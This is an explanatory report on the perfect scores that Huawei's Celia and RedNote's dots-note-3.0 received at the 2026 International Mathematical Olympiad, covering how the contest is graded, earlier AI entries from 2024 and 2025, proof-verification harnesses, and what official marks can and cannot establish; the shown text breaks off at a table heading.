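# The perfect AI scores of Huawei and RedNote at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad

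## The contest, its scoring and the terms needed

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for pre-university students, with six proof problems worth 42 points in total. In July 2026, two Chinese companies each announced that an AI system had scored all 42 points on that month's problems. Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and phones, used a system named Celia. The social media company Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, used one named dots-note-3.0. The contest's own graders marked both systems' solutions.

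### Format and marking

Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. The IMO's *Regulations* allow them pens, rulers and compasses, and forbid books, calculators and computers. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), geometry and number theory. The IMO gives the planned order of difficulty as problems 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so each day starts with its easiest problem and ends with its hardest.

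Full marks require a complete and correct argument. For example, a student might be asked for the sum of the first n odd numbers, a question far below olympiad level. The first four sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, so the student might correctly answer n², but these cases don't prove that the pattern continues. It does continue, because the next odd number is always 2n + 1, and adding that to n² gives (n + 1)². At the IMO, the answer without the proof would earn little or nothing, depending on the marking scheme, because nearly all the credit is for the argument.

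Problem 4 of 2026 has the same form. In a game, one player cuts up a paper triangle, trying to force a given angle θ to appear, and contestants must find every θ for which she can always succeed. Evan Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, gives the answer as 180°/n for every whole number n ≥ 2. A contestant might guess this short answer, but a solution must also prove that she has a winning strategy for each of these angles and that her opponent can always stop her for any other angle.

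The IMO calls its marking process coordination. The host country supplies a group of coordinators for each problem, led by a problem captain, and a chief coordinator oversees all the groups. A marking scheme prepared before the exam sets out what partial progress is worth. The Jury, made up of the national team leaders, approves the scheme. After the exam, the coordinators read each script, and the contestant's team leader and deputy read it independently. The two sides then meet and try to agree on a score. If they cannot, the dispute goes to the problem captain, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury.

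The host country supplies the coordinators, so the leaders of the country that proposed each problem mark the home team's solutions to it instead. For China in 2026, that meant leaders from Luxembourg, Ukraine, Russia, Switzerland, Latvia and Taiwan, going by the list of proposers in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, described coordinating at the 2024 and 2025 contests in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). Coordinators first attempt the problem themselves, because they have to write the marking scheme before they see any student scripts. The first draft for Chen's 2024 problem took most of a day. It had items labelled A to K, but only two, worth one point each, mattered for almost all scripts, and most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7. The 2025 scheme fitted less well. The coordinators argued for a long time over one deduction that Chen thinks they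 never had to apply, and they failed to foresee several mistakes that students made, such as a small, fixable slip that made the final constant too low.

According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, marks that a scheme does not settle depend on input from leaders and on discussion among coordinators and problem captains, which keeps the marks consistent, and the schemes are confidential. Anyone who marks olympiad solutions outside this process works without those colleagues and without having read a hundred other attempts at the same problem. This report therefore distinguishes official grading, meaning marking by IMO coordinators, from marks given by a company, an outside tester or another AI model.

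### Medals and cutoffs

Medals are awarded by rank, and under the Regulations no more than half the contestants may receive one unless two thirds of the Jury agree. Gold, silver and bronze should be in a ratio of about 1:2:3. Because many contestants tie, no set of cutoffs gives exactly these proportions, so the Jury has to choose among the possible cutoffs. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Joseph Myers, 2026) describes a procedure introduced in 2015 to limit self-interest, in which the leaders vote on charts of how many medals each option would give, without seeing the corresponding scores.

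Half the field in 2026 was 333 contestants. The Jury could award either 20 fewer medals than that or 16 more, and it chose the larger number, awarding 55 gold, 105 silver and 189 bronze. The cutoffs were 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. Gold therefore required at least the equivalent of four complete solutions plus one point.

Such a cutoff depends on how students did on that year's paper, and an easier paper raises it. The standard for "gold-medal level", a phrase that AI companies like, therefore changes from year to year. Chen finds medal comparisons between humans and computers more distracting than helpful, and recommends reading the problems and solutions instead. A perfect score does not depend on the Jury's cutoff, though it still depends on how hard the six problems were.

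The rules also favour complete solutions over partial progress on several problems. A contestant without a medal receives an honourable mention for scoring a full 7 on any one problem. In 2026, one South African contestant scored 13 points without fully solving any problem and got no mention, while two teammates with 12 points each got one because they had fully solved Problem 1. China Education News reported 141 honourable mentions (任, 2026, *2026年第67届国际数学奥林匹克（IMO2026）闭幕式举行*). That leaves 176 contestants, more than a quarter of the field, who received neither a medal nor a mention and so did not fully solve any of the six problems, even though their countries had selected them to compete.

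### The human results of 2026

The contestants sat the papers in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. There were 666 of them in 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven scored 42, according to 钟's *2026 IMO中国满分屠榜，上海中学横扫金牌，团体总分232分第26次登顶* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT168: three from China, two from the United States and one each from South Korea and the United Kingdom. A score of 39 was enough for joint ninth place. China won the team ranking with 232 points out of 252, and the United States came second with 207.

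Teams' scores on each problem indicate how hard it was. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* pages list these scores for China, the United States, Singapore, Switzerland and South Africa, and the British Mathematical Olympiad published its own team's scores. A team of six can win at most 42 points on a problem.

| Team (rank) | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
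| China (1) | 42 | 35 | 35 | 42 | 42 | 36 | 232 |
| United States (2) | 42 | 28 | 27 | 42 | 38 | 30 | 207 |
| Singapore (4) | 42 | 24 | 10 | 40 | 37 | 16 | 169 |
| United Kingdom (equal 8) | 42 | 19 | 8 | 42 | 41 | 11 | 163 |
| Switzerland (38) | 36 | 16 | 8 | 30 | 29 | 3 | 122 |
| South Africa (57) | 39 | 6 | 2 | 31 | 14 | 2 | 94 |
| Mean per contestant | 6.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 27.4 |

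The bottom row averages the scores of 36 students, so it only approximates the mean of all 666. It overstates that mean because all six teams finished in the top half. Their average was 27.4 points, while the median across the whole contest was 16. The row is more useful as a guide to which problems were hard. Problems 1 and 4 were the accessible ones, as planned. Problem 2, a geometry problem, was meant to be easier than Problem 5 but turned out harder, and only 16 of the 36 students solved Problem 2 completely. Twelve solved Problem 6 and eight solved Problem 3. It is less clear which of those two was harder, because the four strongest teams lost more points on Problem 3 and the Swiss lost more on Problem 6.

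### Terms for the AI systems

Recent AI entries to the olympiad are built around a language model, a program that continues a given text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The program does this using a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training on huge amounts of text. A checkpoint is one saved version of the parameters. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run.

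A model usually runs inside a harness, the software that controls what prompts it receives, which tools it can use and how its outputs are combined. The harness can have a large effect on the score. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models on the 2026 problems in two harnesses, the model provider's own coding agent and a system called AutoFyn. By the testers' unofficial marking, GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, rose from 20.7 points to 32.0 with no change to the model itself, which would take it from a bronze medal to a gold one. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that started higher, gained 2.0 points. An olympiad score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and their contributions are hard to separate unless someone has run the same model in different harnesses.

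Many harnesses use language models both to write proofs and to act as verifiers, which judge whether a proof is correct and list its faults. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the chip maker NVIDIA entered in 2026. Its verifier grades proofs without a reference solution, giving 1 to a proof that is complete and correct, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions and 0 to one with a fatal error or omission. Passing a wrong proof is called a false accept, and rejecting a correct one a false reject. Moshkov and colleagues caution that acceptance by their verifier does not by itself imply that official graders would agree.

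Writing and verifying combine into a generate-verify-refine loop. The model writes a batch of candidate proofs, the verifier checks them for flaws, and the model revises the more promising ones to address those flaws. This repeats until a proof passes or the system reaches its computing limit. The computation used while solving a problem is called test-time compute, as distinct from the computation used earlier to train the model. NVIDIA's run on the six problems generated about 2.31 billion tokens and used 4,800 GPU-hours (the hours worked by each graphics processor, added together). Two systems with equal scores may have used very different amounts of computation, which a company that reports only the score doesn't disclose.

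In reinforcement learning, a model in training makes several attempts at a problem, a grader scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A simple program can grade a numerical answer by comparing it with the correct one. Proofs can't be graded by such a simple comparison, so a verifier usually grades them. If the verifier accepts bad arguments, training makes the model more likely to produce them. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the procedure has no difference to learn from. Moshkov and colleagues kept 9,597 problems that their starting model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, as judged by another model.

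The proofs so far have all been natural-language proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose, and a reader has to check them. A formal proof is written in a programming language, usually Lean, and software checks that every step is justified. The software does not check whether the Lean statement means the same as the exam problem, or whether the formal proof covers everything in any accompanying prose solution. *Magenta* (2026), a paper on a system that links the two kinds of proof, describes an extra check for both, used on the 2026 problems. After the Lean check, a judge compares the original problem and the prose solution with the Lean statement and proof. It marks the solution incomplete if they differ in substance, or if an argument in the prose has no counterpart in the Lean code.

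## How AI systems scored at the olympiads of 2024 and 2025

An AI entry first reached medal level on IMO problems in 2024, with 28 of the 42 points. Its proofs were formal, and most took days to compute. In 2025 two systems scored 35, the minimum for gold, with natural-language proofs written within the students' time limit. Both failed on Problem 6.

### 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran its program AlphaGeometry 2 on the one geometry problem from the 2024 olympiad and a second program, AlphaProof, on the other five problems.

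*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) explains that AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean as a series of short commands called tactics. At each step, Lean lists the facts established so far and the goals still open, and AlphaProof chooses a tactic that changes this list. For example, one tactic replaces the goal "P and Q" with two separate goals, P and Q. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

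A neural network with 3 billion parameters guides the choice. It reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go, uses both outputs to decide which line of argument to extend. It gives each tactic a score and follows the highest. Leaving out one tuning setting, the score is

Q + c × p × √N / (n + 1)

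Q is larger when the proof seems closer to its end, and p is the probability that the network assigns to the tactic. N is the number of times the search has chosen any tactic at this point, n is the number of times it has chosen this one, and c controls the weight of exploration. For a tactic with p = 0.2 when N is 100, the second term is 2c if the search has never tried the tactic and 0.2c if it has chosen it nine times. In the latter case, the search chooses another tactic unless Q is high.

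When AlphaProof splits a goal into parts, it must prove all of them, so it searches first on the part that looks hardest. In training, it loses one point per tactic, but where a proof branches, only the longest branch counts. Two branches of five tactics each therefore score better than branches of two and eight, which encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly.

Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of problems, and people had written few of them in Lean. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about a million problems from prose into about 80 million Lean statements. On a sample of 50 IMO problems, the last version of the translator before the contest got 60% right. Even a wrong translation was useful for training, because it was still a definite mathematical statement. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and its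 network trained on the attempts that Lean confirmed. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the main training took about 80,000. Hubert and colleagues think that training on this scale is beyond most university groups.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem while trying to solve it. Gemini produces hundreds of thousands of these variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and a copy of AlphaProof trains on them until it can prove the original or runs out of computing time. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past IMO problems outside geometry. It solved 33.2% of them with two TPU-minutes per problem, 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours, and 58.3% with this extra training, at 500 TPU-days per problem. Even with the extra training, it solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 72.6% in algebra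 and 75.7% in number theory.

For the 2024 contest, the developers also froze the system before the problems came out, and experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. They could not translate Problem 5, on combinatorics, until after the first day. Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof, so another Gemini model generated 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof discarded wrong candidates by disproving them in searches of up to ten minutes. This removed 99% of the wrong answers on Problem 1 and 98% on Problem 2, but only 7% on Problem 6.

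AlphaProof then proved all three problems, each after two to three days of training on variants. Only five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6. The two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5, remained unsolved.

AlphaGeometry 2 was far quicker, finding a proof for Problem 4 in 19 seconds once people had translated the problem for it. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E to the diagram so that angle AEB was a right angle, which created the similar triangles the proof needed.

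DeepMind had two mathematicians mark the solutions by the IMO's rules: Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. They gave full marks on all four solved problems, for a total of 28, one point below the gold threshold of 29. A student with four complete solutions could have won gold by earning a single point for partial progress on either of the other two problems. AlphaProof could not earn partial credit this way, because it counts a problem as solved only when Lean accepts a complete proof.

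### 2025: two natural-language systems reach 35

DeepMind's main entry in 2025 was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. It read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in prose, so nobody had to translate the problems or the proofs. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it finished within the 4.5-hour limit. It solved Problems 1 to 5 completely and scored 35.

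The company had prepared this version for the task by training it further on data about multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, giving it access to a collection of high-quality solutions, and adding general advice on IMO problems to its instructions.

IMO coordinators graded the Gemini proofs by the criteria they used for students, which the contest had not done for AI companies before that year. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". The IMO approved only the answers and, as Luong and Lockhart acknowledge, did not validate the system, the process or the underlying model. The evidence that Gemini kept to the time limit and had no human help is therefore Google's own statement.

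OpenAI's 35 points came from an unreleased experimental model. Willison's blog post *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* collects what the researchers said about it. The model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in prose. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, and OpenAI settled a score only once all three agreed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) also records that the medallists, not the IMO, did the grading, which became part of a dispute over how AI entries should be marked. OpenAI had declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was working on reasoning in natural language.

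OpenAI disclosed less about its method than DeepMind had about AlphaProof. Its researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. One of them, Noam Brown, said the model had no IMO-specific training and reasons for hours, while the company's earlier model o1 took seconds. He also said new techniques had made language models much better at tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing proofs that take an expert hours to grade. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a two-month effort by a team of three.

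OpenAI and Google both published their proofs, so mathematicians could check OpenAI's marks. The difference in graders therefore matters less for the score than it would if the proofs were unpublished. Google's proofs were officially graded, but for both companies the only evidence that they kept to the time limit and the ban on tools is their own account.

Neither system solved Problem 6, and very few students did. Willison's post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, named after Google's announcement, reports that 6 of the 630 contestants solved it completely and 55 others earned partial credit. OpenAI's model responded that it could not solve the problem. Five students outscored both systems with perfect scores, according to the newspaper Dawn (2025).

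### The same five problems with public models

Publicly available models could also reach this level. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop that generates, verifies and refines solutions, and ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The loop solved Problems 1 to 5 with each model.

The loop starts by prompting the model for a rigorous proof, or for partial results if it can't find a complete one. The first drafts were poor. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per query, and it nearly always ran out before finishing a problem. The second step therefore prompts the model to review and improve its draft, which gives it another 32,768 tokens.

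The same model then acts as verifier and lists the proof's faults in two classes. A critical error breaks the argument. The verifier's instructions give the example of inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, this would make 2 greater than 4.) A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks an adequate argument, and the verifier accepts it provisionally so that it can check the rest. An optional step removes faults listed by mistake. The model then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes verification five times.

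Repeating the check guards against an occasional oversight. If the verifier missed an error 30% of the time, and each miss was independent of the others, the error would survive five checks about 0.2% of the time. But a model that checks its own work may well make the same mistake every time, in which case repetition helps much less. Huang and Yang say that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but this is their impression from using it, and they did not measure it.

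For comparison, Huang and Yang cite MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics contests. It had each model write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the points this way (about 13 of 42), Grok-4 21.4% (about 9) and GPT-5 38.1% (about 16). Huang and Yang put their result at about 85.7%, which would be 36 points, one more than five complete solutions earn. The two sets of figures come from different graders. The evidence for the loop's score is the proofs, which the paper prints in full.

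The prompts in the first version of the work also included human hints, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and coordinates for Problem 2. Huang and Yang later removed both hints and still got solutions, but with more computation. The other two models predate the contest. GPT-5 came out afterward, so its training data may have included the problems.

A later test avoids most of these doubts. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The loop scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd. Much of the gap between public models and gold level in 2025 was therefore due to the lack of such a harness. Other groups developed the approach further. For DeepSeekMath-V2, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained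 models for the separate roles.

The loop also failed to solve Problem 6 with any of the three models. The task is to cover a grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly found that 4,048 tiles are enough, which is the easy part. It then tried to prove that fewer would not be enough, but it assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows. This is wrong because a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another.

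### Formal systems in 2025

Lean systems did about as well as the natural-language ones on most problems, though they still needed people to translate the statements. The IMO invited ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to take part officially. According to the company's report, *Seed-Prover* (2025), its geometry program solved Problem 2 in two seconds once the statement had been translated by hand. Its Lean prover solved Problems 3, 4 and 5 before the 18 July submission deadline and Problem 1 afterwards.

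Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and revises it in response to Lean's error messages, whereas AlphaProof searches one tactic at a time. On the hardest problems, Seed-Prover first generates about 5,000 conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each. After days of computation, it has proved several thousand facts, and it uses a few hundred of the most promising in the main proof.

The American company Harmonic also reported formal solutions to Problems 1 to 5, in *Aristotle* (2025). Its system Aristotle drafts a proof in prose, breaks it into small lemmas, translates these into Lean and searches for a proof of each. It then revises the lemmas that fail. The search resembles AlphaProof's but uses a model with more than 200 billion parameters.

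On Problem 4, one of Aristotle's prose drafts confused a sequence that decreases at some point with one that decreases at every step, a mistake a human reader could easily miss. The argument could not be formalized in Lean as written, so Aristotle corrected it during the translation.

Lean also makes some easy arguments hard to write. The problem that ByteDance finished late was Problem 1, which contestants expect to be the easiest. A natural solution uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a picture but awkward to state and prove in Lean, and Aristotle found a more algebraic argument instead.

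### Comparing the years

The table lists the main entries from 2024 and 2025 alongside three from 2026. The language and time cells for Celia and dots-note-3.0 are blank because those details depend on what each company has disclosed.

| Year | System | Score | Gold cutoff | Language | Time | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Formal | Up to three days per problem | Gowers and Myers, by arrangement with DeepMind |
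| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | Natural | Within 4.5 hours per session | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI experimental model | 35 | 35 | Natural | Within 4.5 hours per session | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover | Four problems by the deadline, a fifth later | 35 | Formal | Up to several days | Proof-checking software |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | 29 | Natural | Within 4.5 hours per session | IMO coordinators |
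| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | 29 | | | IMO coordinators |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 | 29 | | | IMO coordinators |

NVIDIA's 30 points won gold in 2026 but would have been five points short in 2025. The cutoff varies because the Jury sets it by rank. In 2025, nine in ten contestants scored zero on Problem 6, so they needed full marks on the other five problems to reach the gold cutoff of 35.

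A medal cutoff adjusts for how hard the paper was for students, which can differ from how hard it is for a machine. In 2024, AlphaProof solved the problem that only five students solved, but failed on Problem 5, which the organisers had meant to be easier. It would probably have done better on a paper with less combinatorics.

Close results can also earn different medals. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems completely in 2024 and took silver. NVIDIA's system also solved four completely in 2026, but it took gold because, as Moshkov and colleagues report, it earned one point on each of the other two. The larger advance was that NVIDIA's system needed no translation into Lean and kept to the contest's time limit.

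The best AI systems of 2025 scored 35 points, and Celia and dots-note-3.0 scored 42 in 2026, but the 2026 paper had no problem as hard as the 2025 tiling problem, Problem 6. Only six students solved that problem, whereas twelve students from just six teams solved Problem 6 in 2026. The perfect scores therefore don't establish that either Celia or dots-note-3.0 would have solved the tiling problem.

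## What official grading established in 2026

The 2026 contest closed on 20 July with a ceremony at Shanghai High School (IMO, 2026). News of Huawei's perfect score appeared on the evening of 21 July, and news of RedNote's appeared the next morning. Both companies presented their scores as official. Official marks are good evidence that the proofs are correct, but coordinators see only the finished proofs. The companies' own accounts are almost the only evidence of how the systems produced them.

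### The announcements

At 22:33 on 21 July, the Chinese web portal 中华网 published a short press item, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026). According to the item, the IMO had specially invited Huawei's "competition agent", which won gold with full marks. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in steps, often using tools.) The item ends with an English quotation from IMO president Gregor Dolinar, who congratulated Huawei and said that its solutions "have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". The news agency AFP also reported a statement about Celia that Huawei made on 22 July.

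*小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), which the Chinese portal 网易 took from the technology outlet QbitAI, reported by 10:06 on 22 July that the IMO had officially assessed RedNote's dots-note-3.0 and found all six solutions correct. That evening, Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, credited RedNote with the first perfect score by an AI model.

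Dolinar's sentence is the best evidence for Huawei's score, but it comes second-hand from a financial news feed, in an item with a disclaimer warning readers not to trade on it. The IMO's own site offers no confirmation. On 27 November its news page still had nothing about AI results, and the latest posts were about the closing ceremony and the year's Fields Medallists (IMO, 2026). The quotation is probably genuine, because it is attributed to the head of the contest, who could easily have disowned it, and it resembles the statement that Dolinar gave Google in 2025.

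There seems to be no equivalent quotation about RedNote. The company said in the statement reported by AFP that it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (3 August 2026) gives the marks as 7 points on each problem and reproduces an image posted by Chao Qiao, who leads the later stages of training for RedNote's models. These accounts all trace back to the company, but RedNote has also put its proofs online, so mathematicians can judge them without relying on the reported marks.

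### How the companies took part

The IMO does not appear to have published rules for the 2026 AI entries. Its Regulations provide for teams from invited countries, and an AI system cannot be a member of such a team. When a company announces a gold medal, it means its system's score reached the students' cutoff for gold.

This account of the procedure therefore relies on what the entrants and reporters have said. The procedure began with an invitation, at least in Huawei's case. It is unclear how the IMO chose which companies to invite, or whether it turned any away.

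According to QbitAI's article, the AI teams received each day's three problems only after the students' exam for that day had ended, and AFP gives the same order of events. This protected the students' exam, since no AI solution could exist while they were still writing. It also created a small risk for the AI test, because students can discuss the problems once they leave the hall, and solutions may appear online where a system with internet access could find them while still working. Moshkov and colleagues state that the system NVIDIA entered had no internet access, but a coordinator can't tell from a proof whether a system had it.

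The organisers supplied the problems as LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset their papers. Moshkov and colleagues report this for NVIDIA's system, and 机器之心 reports it for RedNote's. QbitAI adds that dots-note-3.0 read the problems in English and that each team had to return its answers as a PDF by a deadline. QbitAI and AFP don't say how long the teams had, but Moshkov and colleagues report that NVIDIA had the same 4.5 hours per day as the students. The other companies presumably had the same time limit, but nobody seems to have said so publicly.

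RedNote stated that "any form of human intervention was strictly prohibited" during the test, and QbitAI reported that staff were there only to keep the system running. That rule is sensible but leaves some room for interpretation. Restarting a crashed program is clearly maintenance. If an engineer saw that the system had made no progress on Problem 3 and gave it more processors, that would be closer to help, and a rule would have to state whether it was allowed.

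Finally, coordinators marked the PDFs. QbitAI says the coordinators came from several countries and applied the official standard. Team leaders agree students' scores with the coordinators, but it isn't clear who, if anyone, did this for the AI systems. This hardly matters for a complete proof, because there are no further points to argue for, but it could matter more for partial credit.

NVIDIA and RedNote separately give matching descriptions of the problem format and the official marking. The organisers also handed out the problems and collected the answers, so they would have known if a PDF came in late. The evidence is weaker for what happened in between, which only the companies could see. Each company is the only source for its claims about which model ran, what tools it used and the absence of human help.

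### What the marks can and cannot establish

The marks establish that each company submitted six written solutions that deserve full credit by the standard applied to students. They are stronger evidence than a company's own marking or another AI model's, because coordinators share a marking scheme and see many students' attempts. The coordinators also did not give every AI entry full marks, and NVIDIA received 30 points.

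The IMO keeps its problems secret until the exam, so no model could have trained on them beforehand, an assurance that later tests lack. QbitAI quotes an AI researcher who argues that anything on the internet soon ends up in training data, so only unpublished problems make a fair test. A model may still have trained on older problems that resemble the new ones, as the students have.

The marks do not show how much computation a system used, or how many proofs it wrote before the company submitted one. The number of proofs matters because a system with only a 10% chance of solving a problem in a single attempt would have a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, chance of writing at least one correct proof in 50 independent attempts. A system that then picks out the correct proof itself has shown real skill at judging proofs, but if a mathematician on the staff picks it out, a good part of the achievement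 is human. The coordinators could not tell who chose the proof from the PDF they receive, since it would be the same in either case.

Moshkov and colleagues report that NVIDIA's system produced 384 attempts at each problem in its first round, from which the software eventually chose a single proof. This is not improper, since students also discard bad ideas on scrap paper. But a score of 42 doesn't measure how reliably a system solves a problem when it has only one try.

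Official grading also doesn't show how reliably the whole system would repeat its score. A system with a 90% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, would get all six right 53% of the time. At 80% per problem, it would do so about once in four contests. A system with one perfect score might therefore still miss at least one problem in about half of its runs. A more precise estimate would require running the same system, unchanged, on many more new problems.

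### The IMO's caveats and its critics

The IMO stated these limits in 2025, when Dolinar cautioned that it could not validate the companies' methods, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Zira Daily reported that the organisers said the companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems, and that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used.

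No similar warning from the IMO seems to be on record for 2026. Its absence means little, because the only words of Dolinar's in circulation are those in Huawei's press item. In 2025, too, the quotation that Google DeepMind (2025) published had no caveats, and the public learned of them through the press. If anything, the 2026 wording is more restrained. Dolinar wrote that Google had "reached the much-desired milestone" with a gold medal score, and called its solutions astonishing. He credited Huawei's solutions with 42 points but didn't mention a medal. Nothing in the procedure reported for 2026 would have let the IMO check computing power or human involvement any better than before.

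Some people at the 2025 IMO criticised its arrangements for AI companies. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark AI solutions on the spot, presumably so that the companies could publish quickly. The coordinator found this disappointing and was sceptical of any claim that coordinators had verified an AI result. Marks given at a party bypass the usual coordination. There was also no formal agreement on how AI companies could take part, and nothing obliged them to publish bad results, whereas the IMO publishes students' scores even when they are zero.

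The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) is harsher and calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", since asking a couple of individual coordinators is very different from going through channels that the IMO's officials have endorsed. The post favors a controlled test, with public conditions set by someone outside the companies, and expresses regret that news coverage went to AI systems when it could have gone to students. The charge of misrepresentation is too strong for Google's 35 points, which the IMO's president confirmed. The complaint about missing public conditions was a fair criticism of every company that took part.

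The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, had a similar problem that month. Members of its international committee learned that sponsorship talks had led to invitations for AI companies. IOI's *ic 2025 jul minutes* (2025) record that one member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning, with lack of transparency among the main concerns.

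The 2026 contest seems to have addressed part of this criticism. The companies describe a set time for receiving the problems, a deadline and marking by official graders. They also announced their results after the closing ceremony. Willison quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that the IMO Board had asked companies in 2025 to delay announcing their results. But the demand for public conditions remains unmet as long as the IMO publishes neither its rules for AI systems nor a list of the companies that entered and their scores.

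Publishing such rules is feasible, since the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, or IOAI (2026), did so the same summer for AI models. Only representatives who have registered in advance may submit official results, and the model must submit its answers itself through an account that the organisers provide. Within 30 minutes of the end of each day's competition, it must also write a short technical report on each problem, which the organisers later make public. Outsiders still need to trust the company, because a report written by the model is weak evidence of how the company ran it. But the rules let outsiders see what the entrants agreed to, and direct submission gives staff less opportunity to tidy up the model's answers.

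### Which company was first

The startup Axiom Math claimed 42 points on the 2026 problems before either Huawei or RedNote. It had done so by 17 July, the day after the second exam, with proofs checked by software. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AFP reported that, according to Das's LinkedIn post, all four scored 42. IMO coordinators marked none of these solutions, so Huawei and RedNote can still compete for the first perfect score by an AI under official grading.

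Huawei and RedNote both claim the first perfect score. The headline of Huawei's press item announces the first full marks by an agent, and 钟 (2026) writes in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* that Huawei achieved this before the other AI companies. RedNote said that no large language model had previously earned a perfect score under the IMO's official judging. Read literally, the claims are compatible, because Huawei's is about agents and RedNote's is about language models. But the distinction is thin, since QbitAI describes RedNote's dots-note-3.0 as also working like an agent, reasoning in prose and running Python code.

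Going by the two Chinese articles, Huawei's news came out about eleven and a half hours before RedNote's. These are the times when the portals posted their copies, and the companies may have released their statements earlier. The times also don't show which set of proofs the coordinators finished marking first, which nobody has made public. Since both systems worked on the same problems in the same two days, it is most reasonable to say that they share the record.

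Much of the press has credited RedNote with being first anyway. QbitAI called RedNote's dots-note-3.0 the first Chinese model to receive official gold-level recognition and the second in the world, after Google's, a count that excludes Huawei. As late as 14 August, 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026) described the model as the first AI with full marks in the history of official IMO grading, which covers only two contests.

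### Known official entrants

Three entrants are known to have received official marks in 2026.

| Entrant | Score | Evidence for the official score | Reported conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
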